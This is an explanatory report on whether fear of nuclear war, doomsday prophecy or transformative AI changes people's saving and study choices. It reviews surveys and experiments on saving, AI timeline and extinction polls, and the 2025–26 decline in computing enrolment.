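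The result depends on how the countries are weighted. Slemrod gave larger countries more weight, reasoning that their figures were probably more reliable. When he weighted all countries equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points, which chance alone could have produced. Leaving out the United States made little difference. However, Sweden saved as small a share of its income as the United States did, although only 30% of Swedes expected war, compared with 55% of Americans. With twenty countries and six explanatory factors, it is hard to separate the effect of fear from other differences between countries.

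The effect is also implausibly large. If 10 more people in every 100 came to expect a war and nobody else changed, those ten would have to cut their saving by an average of 41% of their income for the national saving rate to fall by 4.1 points. The woman in the earlier worked example cut her saving by only 27% of her income after coming to see a 50% chance of extinction. Fear might have risen among the other ninety as well, but it would have had to rise a lot to explain the effect. Besides, some of the people who answered "50%" probably meant that they had no idea, as people often do when asked about their own chances of survival.

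At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, but by 1989 only 29% did, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992). If Slemrod's comparison of countries had measured the effect of fear, this decline in fear should have raised American saving by more than nine percentage points. Instead, the personal saving rate fell from over 10% of disposable income in the early 1980s to about 1% in the mid-2000s.

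Economists have other explanations for low American saving. *An Explanation of the Behavior of Personal Savings in the United States*, by Sheshinski and Tanzi, suggests that high interest rates in the 1980s did not encourage people to save partly because people over 65 held so much of the country's wealth and received more than half of all interest income. Borrowing also became easier. Factors like these could have hidden a small effect of fear, but they could hardly have hidden one of nine points.

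The best evidence for a small effect comes from comparing individuals. An earlier study by Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey found no consistent link between fear of war and national saving in several advanced countries, but among Americans who saved, the more fearful saved less. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the evidence at that stage was supportive but not conclusive, and nobody had designed a survey to test the idea.

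Russett and Slemrod then ran such a survey by telephone in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be running them down. Changes in how much they saved, and their plans for future saving relative to their current saving, were also less favourable to saving. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

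The psychological adjustment matters because a gloomy person may expect war and also see little point in saving, without either belief causing the other. But the researchers could adjust only for the kinds of gloom their questions measured. Money trouble is another problem, since someone who has just lost a job may save nothing and take a darker view of the world. To separate the effect of fear from these influences, researchers would have to change some people's fear at random and then follow their savings, as the Italian experiment tried to do with beliefs about life expectancy.

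Fear could lower saving without making people expect a shorter future. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) studied households after an Italian earthquake. People in the damaged area saved less, although precautionary saving should have risen. Their income expectations were much the same as those of people elsewhere, and only about 12% had home insurance, which suggests they had not become much more worried about another disaster. The study concludes that the earthquake had made them less patient.

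Thinking about nuclear war might also make people want to live for the moment. This would be quite different from the life-cycle calculation, in which how much people save depends on the probability and date of the disaster. If saving falls because of distress, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and can't sleep may cut their saving more than a calm person who puts it at 40%.

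Economists seem to have largely dropped the subject after the Cold War ended. The 1990 survey is good evidence that frightened people saved less than others, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to fear. On schooling, Slemrod suggested that the threat of war might also discourage people from investing in their skills, but he did not test this.

### Money before and after the end of the world

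People answering surveys about their fears may also not mean what they say. Slemrod combined several polls and concluded that between a quarter and a half of Americans had thought a nuclear war likely within five years. Someone convinced of this would have little reason to save for old age, yet the country went on saving about a tenth of its income. Either many of these people thought they would survive, or they didn't believe their answers strongly enough to act on them.

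In 2011, a group of economists found a way to test whether people sincerely believed a doomsday prediction. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host, had announced that on 21 May God would take the saved to heaven, and that everyone else would suffer on earth until 21 October, when all of creation would be destroyed. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. His followers said money would be worthless to everyone after 21 May.

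Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, went to Camping's Bible study meetings in California in the two weeks before the date. They asked each person which sums, up to $500, they would wait four weeks for rather than take $5 now. They then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count, and if it did, they drew one of the sums at random. If the person had chosen to wait for that sum, they received a cheque for it dated four weeks later. Otherwise they received a $5 cheque that they could cash at once. People do best by answering honestly, because their answers decide only whether they get the sum, not how large it is.

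The researchers made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return soon but refuse to name a date. Half of the Adventists were willing to wait for $7 or less, much like ordinary people in studies of patience. Of the 23 Camping followers, 22 turned down every sum, including $500, and the other asked for at least $200.

These choices make sense only if the followers were nearly certain that the world would end. A Camping follower who was as patient as the typical Adventist would normally wait four weeks for $7. If he thought there was a 50% chance that the world would end first, he should have waited for $14, because he would have only a 50% chance of enjoying the money. If he was 90% sure, he should have waited for $70. To refuse $500, he had to be at least 98.6% sure.

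Refusing to wait also cost a lot, since someone willing to wait for anything above $5 would have received $79 on average if the coin tosses led to the draw. Participants chose privately, so they were probably not just showing off their faith to friends. If they had merely doubted that the researchers would pay, the Adventists should have been wary too, though the Adventists may have had less reason to be suspicious of outsiders that month.

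The experiment was small, and the people in it were probably not typical. About half of those who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the experiment seemed too much like gambling or like work on a holy day, so the strictest believers may have been missing. The researchers could not offer thousands of dollars because their ethics rules barred sums large enough to put pressure on people, and a choice about $5 is very different from a choice about a pension or a degree. Believers may have made larger sacrifices outside the experiment, since several told the researchers that they were spending their savings or closing their businesses, as newspapers had reported of others.

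Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can be certain of a doomsday partly because they choose what to believe. In their model, complete faith earns a place in heaven and half-hearted faith earns nothing, so people either believe fully or not at all. Believers then save too little. If doing so would lose them more money, those who were only just persuaded should stop believing. The experiment tested this by giving half of the participants a 50% chance that their choice would count and the others a 6% chance. The difference in odds had no effect, but there were only 23 believers, and nearly all of them refused every later payment, so the test could not show whether anyone had been close to changing their mind. Believing that AI will kill everyone brings no such reward, so the model does not explain why anyone would be certain of extinction.

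The method would work for AI as well. Someone who is almost sure that AI will kill everyone by 2030 should gladly take $100 today and promise to pay $1,000 in 2031. So should someone who firmly believes in abundance, since money would be nearly worthless by then. Someone with the replacement belief should refuse, because they would need the $1,000 more than ever. People make similar trades in bond markets on a far larger scale.

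### After the date passes

The best-known account of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who said that aliens would rescue her followers before a great flood on 21 December 1954. According to the book, the group believed more strongly after the flood did not come, and began eagerly looking for converts. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that when people's beliefs and behaviour conflict, they change one or the other to relieve the discomfort.

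In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to argue that most of this account is false. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the flood was due, and her closest supporter had lost his job over it. Afterwards Martin took back the prophecy and the group fell apart. The psychologists had also interfered. The followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and on the night itself he begged one of them for help with his doubts. His plea prompted the speech about keeping faith that the psychologists took as evidence for their theory.

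Kelly notes that later research on a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses also found that failed predictions weakened conviction or recruitment. Groups that survive such a failure are easier to study than groups that vanish, so scholars may have overestimated how often belief survives. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to their belief in UFOs even though the flood never came. He thinks the study's flaws do less damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance than Kelly believes.

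Camping's followers first tried to rescue the prediction by moving the deadline. The economists collected 1,538 messages that members posted on an online forum in the month before and the month after 21 May. Two hours after the world was supposed to start ending, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the right time was midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed, somebody pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new deadlines, usually within a day, until 23 May, when Camping announced that the judgment had taken place spiritually.

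Each new deadline gave people who had spent their savings a reason to wait a little longer before rebuilding them. The economists had promised their participants anonymity and could not contact them again, so nobody knows how many went back to saving, or how soon. Forecasts of transformative AI seldom name a day, so someone who has stopped saving because of one could keep moving the date back by a year or two without noticing that the forecast had failed.

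## How many people expect transformative AI soon, and are households saving differently?

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI ending humanity. Far fewer people seem to expect transformative AI within about ten years, and the typical expert forecaster does not expect it that soon. Economists have begun to study whether AI is changing household saving, but so far they have asked about fear of job loss. That fear resembles a mild form of the replacement belief, and we can learn little from it about people who expect extinction or abundance.

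### What expert forecasters expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, "superforecasters" with a strong record of prediction, and members of the public. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

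The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the typical expert on the panel does not have short timelines. A 30-year-old who accepted these figures would expect about a 45% chance that AGI did not yet exist when they retired in 2061. Ana, in the earlier example of two forecasts, saw only a 25% chance but still had good reason to want a pension.

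Experts sound less cautious when asked about AI's effect on society. The panel also used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their impact, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 32%. Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI compared it to the agricultural or industrial revolution, so by that standard these experts see about a one-in-three chance within 14 years. The 35% is an average, which a few confident people may have pulled above the median, and this could explain part of the difference between 35% and 20%.

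Other forecasters give much earlier dates. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year. The review calls Metaculus's definition of AGI poor, so some of the gap between 2033 and 2050 may exist because the two groups are predicting different things.

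Small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts even within one group. In the large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but about seventy years later for machines being able to take over every occupation. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Futures of Intelligence, 2026) attributes the gap to how the questions define the goal. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two answers seem inconsistent. Anyone planning a pension around one of these dates is relying partly on how the question was worded.

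The panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In the spring survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. Underestimating 18 months of progress on software tasks doesn't prove that the experts are wrong about 2050, but it is a good reason to give early dates more weight than the median expert does.

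### Experts on extinction and abundance

Few experts on the panel seem to expect either of the outcomes that would make saving pointless. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate is 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow. If AI can match the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median rises to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

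A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 works out to only about 0.2% a year. The woman in the worked example would save 18 instead of 20 if she thought there was a 5% chance of extinction before her later years. This overstates the effect, because most of the catastrophes the experts had in mind would leave survivors, who would need their savings.

Expert forecasts of growth also fall well short of abundance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought that rapid AI progress would raise growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% in the past two decades. At 5%, incomes double about every 14 years. Someone who expected to share in that growth would have good reason to save less, but nobody could safely stop saving. The median expert saw only a one-in-ten chance of growth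 of 10% or more, and 10% is a third of the rate that households expect in Maresca's model. With rapid progress, American life expectancy would also reach 95 by 2100, which would give people a longer retirement to pay for.

### When the public expects it

Polls rarely ask the public when they expect transformative AI. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) did so in Sweden between June and October 2024, and reported the results in *When Will AI Transform Society?* They invited a random sample of adults, and 1,026 replied. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines able to do every type of job as well as humans, and most of those who did expected it to take more than 20 years. The share of Swedes who expected such machines within ten years was therefore well below 28%.

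More Swedes, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control. This looks inconsistent, but a person could believe that a machine might escape human control and still be unable to do manual work such as plumbing. Larger shares expected a major rise in unemployment (40.9%) and a major improvement in living standards (40.3%), which are milder versions of the replacement and abundance beliefs. The researchers found a large group who expected mainly good outcomes and another, nearly as large, who expected mainly bad ones.

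AI has become far more capable since 2024, and people may now expect transformative AI sooner. But members of the public on the expert panel barely changed their forecasts between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.18 to 7.25 on the Technological Richter Scale, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2037, seven years later than the experts did.

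Workers expect AI to replace many jobs within ten years. In mid-2024, full-time employees in the United States and Japan estimated that generative AI, which produces text and images, would replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website. Their ten-year estimates were 33% in the United States and 30% in Japan. Few of these workers can have expected wages to disappear altogether, because losing a third of jobs would seriously harm the economy but leave most jobs in place.

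### How many people fear extinction

Pollsters ask about extinction much more often than about dates, and the answers vary widely. US figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Yahoo News poll. YouGov and MarketingProfs give earlier answers to a question about concern.

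| Source | Date of poll | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| MarketingProfs | December 2024 | Concerned that AI may end the human race | 36% |
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Common Dreams | September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
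| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Belief in extinction is unlikely to have halved between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than doubled by September. Much of the variation must come from differences between the survey questions. "Destroy humanity", unlike "go extinct", could mean ruining society. Someone can also be concerned about an outcome they think has a 2% chance, and they would count towards the 73% while sensibly changing their pension contributions very little.

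The Argument's 27% is probably the closest figure to a measure of how many people believe in extinction, because the poll asked registered voters what is likely. But a voter who thinks AI will probably kill everyone in the 22nd century can agree with the poll's statement and still need to save for retirement.

When the expert panel asked for probabilities, the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. So although the polls show widespread alarm, the public's estimates of the danger may be quite low.

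The September figures also followed a month of alarming news about AI. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused the companies of acting irresponsibly, and days later a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. Concern may fade again, as fear of nuclear war did. The 10% chance of extinction that alarmed many readers would also lower saving only slightly.

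### Telling people that AI will come sooner

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a forecast could shorten people's time horizons, in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machines to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One of these groups was told this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

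Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They also said how worried they were about losing work and which policies they supported, including retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

On average, the forecasts made people slightly more worried and led them to predict automation somewhat sooner. But only the group that read the most distant date, 2060, had a statistically significant increase in worry. Support for the policies hardly changed in any group. Menon and Zhang drew on a theory that people treat distant events as abstract and near ones as concrete, which implies that the nearest date should have caused the most alarm. They suggest that readers may have found 2060 more believable.

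Menon and Zhang tested only one short text, which is a weak treatment, and they did not follow participants over time or ask about saving. Participants could also have accepted the forecast for society but not for themselves, as the Italians did with life expectancy. Still, the result suggests that publishing an early forecast will not, by itself, make many people change their plans.

### What has changed since March 2024

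A repeat of the experiment might go differently today, because rapid progress has made early dates easier to believe. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports rising worry about AI, including about job losses, with young adults' concern continuing to climb. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Most people now want regulation even without being shown a forecast. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

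Fear for one's own job has risen less clearly. In December 2024, 72% of American adults were not concerned about AI costing them their job or hours, so at most 28% were. In February and March 2026, 29% of adults were worried about this, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questions and samples differ, so there may still have been a change. The 29% is also a share of all adults, including the 30% of the sample who had no job to lose. Among those who had one, about 41% were worried.

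Annenberg questioned mostly the same people again in June and July. Within four months, the share who opposed a new data centre in their own area had risen from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to harm the country over ten years had hardly changed, from 42% to 39%. Villagers in Malawi also responded to a change close to home, when treatment came within walking distance.

### Opinions that people form on the spot

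Almost everyone who is asked when AI will replace most workers gives an answer, including people who have never thought about it. In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens with ordinary economic questions. They asked 3,017 American households to predict things such as inflation and stock returns, and after each answer asked whether the person had even a rough expectation before the survey.

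The researchers tested the follow-up question on topics where they could guess the result. Nearly everyone had already formed a view on whether they would die, but few had one on who would win the Malaysian football league.

About 60% of households already had an expectation about inflation, half had one about unemployment, and 35% had one about economic growth. Between 33% and 40% of people who had recently traded shares, or planned to, had no prior expectation about the stock market's return.

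People who had no view before the survey were easier to influence. In one experiment, the researchers mentioned a return of either 2% or 20% while explaining what a return is. Mentioning 20% instead of 2% raised forecasts by 4.9 points among people without a prior view and by 2.6 points among the others. After seeing an expert forecast of inflation, people without a prior view also changed their answers more, but more of their change had worn off two or three days later. A poll about AI taken during a week of alarming news could therefore record strong opinions that many people soon drop.

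The answers were also only weakly related to people's choices. The researchers asked British participants what return they expected from shares and how much of £10,000 they would invest in them. People who expected a return 5 percentage points higher put only about £410 more into shares, far less than standard models predict. The relationship was about 80% stronger among people who already had an expectation before they were asked.

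People without a prior expectation about returns relied more on the default. When the default share of stocks in a £100 portfolio was 80% instead of 20%, they put 29 percentage points more into stocks, compared with 15 points more for people who had an expectation. Outside the experiment, they were also more likely to keep the default contribution rate in their retirement plan. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will end humanity may therefore keep putting 5% of her salary into a pension because her employer set that rate and she has never reviewed it.

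### Believing without acting

The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters directly measured one gap between belief and action. Only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. SmarterArticles points to another gap, since 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

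Someone can expect AI to cause extinction and still vote on other issues and use chatbots, because a single voter can't do much about it and refusing to use a chatbot would not prevent it. Saving is a better test of belief, because a believer gains by spending more now.

If the 27% of voters who think extinction likely all acted like the woman in the worked example who sees a 50% chance of it, each would borrow 7 instead of saving 20. With everyone else still saving 20, average saving would fall by more than a third, to about 13. If the 27% could not borrow and just stopped saving, the average would still fall by 27%. A drop that large would be hard to miss, but no study of savers described here has found anything close to it. The most likely explanation is that most of these voters have no date in mind, or had not thought about the question until someone asked.

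### Worried American workers expect to save less

The best American evidence on saving is in a Boston Fed brief, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026). The researchers added questions to a national survey in December 2024 and December 2025. The share of workers who agreed that they expected to save a smaller portion of their earnings in the following year than in the current one rose from 11% to 21%.

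Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, education, occupation, industry, state, survey year and whether the person had already cut their saving that year. The last adjustment helps separate fear of AI from bad luck or a gloomy outlook.

In theory, people who fear losing their wages should save more as a precaution, so the result appears to have the wrong sign. It is also fragile, because the Boston Fed counted only 116 of the 1,356 workers in the sample as worried about AI, and an 8-point difference amounts to about nine of them. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

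In December 2024, worried workers were about 15 percentage points more likely than unworried ones to expect a lower saving rate. By December 2025 the gap had shrunk to about 5 points, because many more of the unworried workers expected to save less.

Prices seem to have played a large part in this. In 2025, 41% of workers could no longer afford what they had bought the year before. Of these workers, 35% expected their saving rate to fall, compared with 11% of the rest. Being able to afford less raised the chance that a worker expected to save less by about twice as much as worrying about AI did, and the increase was largest for workers with both problems.

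### Worried workers in Luxembourg saved more

Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, in *Threats of AI?*, surveyed workers in Luxembourg and found the opposite. Workers who saw a greater risk that AI and other advanced technologies would replace their jobs or tasks saved more in voluntary pension plans. People who typically work in less stable jobs accounted for most of the effect.

A simple comparison could not show whether worry about technology leads people to save more, because cautious people might both worry about technology and pay into a pension. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects how much risk people see but does not affect their saving in any other way. For example, if workers in one occupation had heard much more about automation for reasons unrelated to their finances, a researcher could check whether they also saved more.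 The method gives a causal answer only if the factor affects saving in no other way, which researchers usually cannot prove.

### How both results could be true

The simplest explanation is that people need spare money to save as a precaution. A worker who spends all her pay on rent and food can't put anything aside, even if she fears redundancy. This fits the American result, given the high cost of living in 2025. It fits the Luxembourg result less well, because workers in unstable jobs drove the increase there, and one would expect them to have the least to spare. The explanation works only if even those workers had some money left over.

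The two studies also measured different things. The American workers predicted what they would do over the next year, and people who expect to lose their jobs soon should also expect to save less once it happens. Suppose a worker usually saves 10% of her pay but raises this to 15% in 2025 after hearing rumours of job cuts. She expects to live on her savings for part of 2026, so she predicts a saving rate of 5% for that year. She would agree that she expects to save less next year, even though she is already saving more as a precaution.

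The American statement could also miss people who planned to save more. Suppose 24 of 100 worried workers plan to save less and 40 plan to save more, while 16 of 100 unworried workers plan to save less and 20 plan to save more. The worried group could easily save more in total, but counting only those who plan to save less would show just that their share was 8 percentage points higher in the worried group.

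The studies also measured different kinds of saving. The Boston researchers treated saving as separate from investing, so a worker who moved money from a bank account into shares because she expected machines to earn more might have said she would save less, even though the accountant with the replacement belief did much the same thing. The Luxembourg researchers counted pension contributions, which people usually can't touch until they retire. A locked pension is little use to someone who loses their job next spring, so these workers may have been more worried about their earning power over decades.

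Age may account for some of the difference too. Worried Americans over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely than younger, unworried workers to expect a lower saving rate. The gap was much smaller for worried younger workers. A 55-year-old who loses her job may struggle to find another and has less time to rebuild her savings, so she may expect to start drawing on them early. But only about 44 of the 116 worried workers were over 45, so this pattern could be partly chance. Older workers who had used AI at work were much less likely to expect a lower saving rate, perhaps because they were better off or more confident of finding another job.

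On balance, the Luxembourg study is better evidence on whether fear of AI makes people save, because it measured contributions and was meant to isolate cause. The American brief is more useful for understanding what that fear does when prices are straining household budgets. Neither tracked the same workers before and after they became worried.

### Experiments on AI news

Some researchers have randomly changed people's expectations about AI to test the effects, but did not then track what those people did with their money. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. They told one randomly chosen group that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs and another that it could replace 47%. All participants predicted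 the share of jobs that AI would replace, along with inflation, investment and growth, before and after hearing the figure.

People moved their predictions only slightly towards the expert figure they heard. In Japan, each point of difference between the expert figure and a person's own one-year forecast moved that forecast by about 0.03 points. Someone who had predicted 10% and then heard 47% would have raised that forecast to only about 11%. Forecasts for later years moved more.

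Japanese workers who came to expect more replacement also expected higher inflation, mainly because they thought companies would invest more, and they became keener to use AI at work. American workers expected weaker demand for labour and thought their own jobs would involve fewer skills, but they did not become more willing to learn to use AI. A frightening forecast may therefore not push workers into retraining.

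The experiment is only indirectly relevant to saving, because the researchers did not ask anyone about their own saving or spending. If households expected abundance, they would spend more straight away, which would push up prices. The Japanese workers did expect prices to rise, but they attributed this to investment by firms rather than spending by households.

A newer experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), does not list saving or spending among its registered outcomes either. Bottan and Preuss registered the study in June 2026 with a planned 1,500 participants. Each participant watches one of three videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic idea. The registered outcomes include expectations about jobs and income, views on taxes and regulation, and whether people sign up for training.

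The surveys of savers would also misclassify some of the people who have changed their plans most. Someone who expects AI to bring abundance may not be worried about losing her job, so the Boston researchers would have counted her as unworried. If she had cut her saving, the effect of worrying about AI would have looked smaller. Someone like Nate Soares, who stopped paying into his retirement account years ago, has little left to cut and might truthfully answer that he expects to save the same share next year.

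## Are students changing what they study, or leaving?

In autumn 2026, American four-year universities had 12.4% fewer undergraduates studying computing than a year earlier, while the country's total number of undergraduates rose by 0.6%. Students who expect AI to transform work soon could switch to a subject they think is safer, leave university, never start, or stay enrolled and put in less effort. Many students have switched subject, although a shortage of junior jobs could explain much of that. Reports of students leaving because of AI cover only a handful of people, and researchers have hardly begun to measure effort.

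### Fewer computing students

The national figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which compares each autumn's enrolment at a panel of institutions with the previous autumn's.

| Change from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | Four-year undergraduate | Two-year undergraduate | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |
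| Health | +6.2% | +4.3% | +2.0% |
| All subjects | +0.3% public, 0.0% private nonprofit | +1.2% (community colleges) | −1.6% |

These estimates are preliminary, and the final ones are due in January. The decline began at least a year earlier. Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied more than 50 million course sections and found that computer science enrolment fell in the academic year 2025–26 for the first time in about two decades, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*.

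Total enrolment changes slowly because it includes students who chose their subject years ago. In 2025, new computer science majors fell by 12.9% in the departments surveyed by the Computing Research Association, but total enrolment fell by only 4.1%. If a degree has four equal year groups and only the newest one shrinks, that group has to shrink by about half to cut the total by 12.4%. The 12.4% fall in 2026 therefore suggests either that far fewer students are starting computing or that some are dropping it partway through. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below.

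### Switching towards AI or away from it

In an October 2025 survey of 3,801 American students by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 47% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their field of study because of AI (Axios, *AI is making college students change majors*, 2026). Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* puts the share at 42% among bachelor's students and 56% among students on associate degrees (normally two years). In the same survey, 16% said they had already changed field because of AI (21% of men and 12% of women). In a separate survey of more than 9,500 first-year students by the education firm EAB, roughly 10% had changed major because AI made them worry about job security (WTOP, 2026).

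Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, point out that Gallup did not ask how AI had shaped these choices. A student who moves from history to data science to prepare for an AI economy counts the same as one who moves from programming to nursing to escape it. Eckhardt and Goldschlag therefore looked at which subjects students chose. They took a standard measure of the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could help with or do, and used it to score 39 groups of degrees by the jobs their young graduates held between 2009 and 2019.

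Enrolment in the fifth of degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computing enrolment fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025, but growth in engineering, business and other exposed subjects more than made up for it. Eckhardt and Goldschlag conclude that students are not avoiding AI-exposed degrees.

The 8% rise since 2017 is weak support for that conclusion, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and much of the growth may have come earlier. The change from 2024 to 2025 is more relevant. More exposed degrees tended to grow more slowly over that year, and the relationship only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A modest shift away from exposed subjects is therefore quite possible. The analysis also ends before the larger fall in computing in 2026.

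Fortune (2026) describes students leaving the majors most exposed to AI for those least likely to be automated. It cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which computer science and computer programming each fell by more than 10% in 2025–26, while healthcare and engineering grew by about 3%. The two accounts differ mainly over engineering, which Fortune treats as relatively safe and Eckhardt and Goldschlag classify as highly exposed. Both could be partly right, since a high exposure score can mean either that AI will replace engineers or make them more productive.

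In a Gallup survey, 16% of students said they had switched subjects because of AI. If most of them had left exposed subjects, enrolment in those subjects would have fallen steeply, but it did not. Many must have moved from one exposed subject to another, moved towards AI, or blamed AI for a change they would have made anyway. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 11% of 80 high-school students said generative AI had made them keener to study computing, and 10% said it had put them off. In 2025, undergraduate computer science enrolment fell at every University of California campus except San Diego, the only one with a new AI major, according to Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*.

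### A shortage of junior jobs

ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that companies have been hiring fewer entry-level software developers. Students usually notice this, so a student could leave computing because of it without having any view about transformative AI.

Suppose a computing graduate earns $90,000 as a junior developer or $45,000 in other work. If 90% of graduates get developer jobs, they earn an average of $85,500, more than the reliable $75,000 they could earn in nursing. If only 60% do, the average falls to $72,000 and nursing looks better. A student who switches to nursing for this reason may still expect to work for 40 years, and may never have thought about AI beyond the current job advertisements.

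Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite studies of engineers, biomedical scientists and college students in general that found people respond to the current job market when they choose a subject. Computing enrolment dipped in the late 1980s and after the dot-com crash, and recovered both times (Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*). *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions* presents an economic model in which students adjust their field of study after either a trade war or widespread adoption of AI.

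AI may have caused the shortage of junior jobs, in which case students are responding to what it has already done. But some of the decline in computing enrolment has other causes. Fewer international students are coming to the United States, partly because of visa restrictions, and a researcher at the Clearinghouse named this as one reason for the decline, alongside AI (KQED). It should matter most for master's programmes, where international enrolment had grown quickly. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also cite a 2026 paper by Morgan Frank and colleagues whose title, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, suggests that some of these jobs weakened too early for generative AI to be the cause.

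The growth in health degrees suggests that the students choosing them don't expect extinction or abundance by the early 2030s. By the earlier break-even reasoning, a four-year nursing degree begun in 2026 would make little sense if they did. They may expect AI to take over office work first and hands-on care much later, or they may simply have heard that hospitals are hiring.

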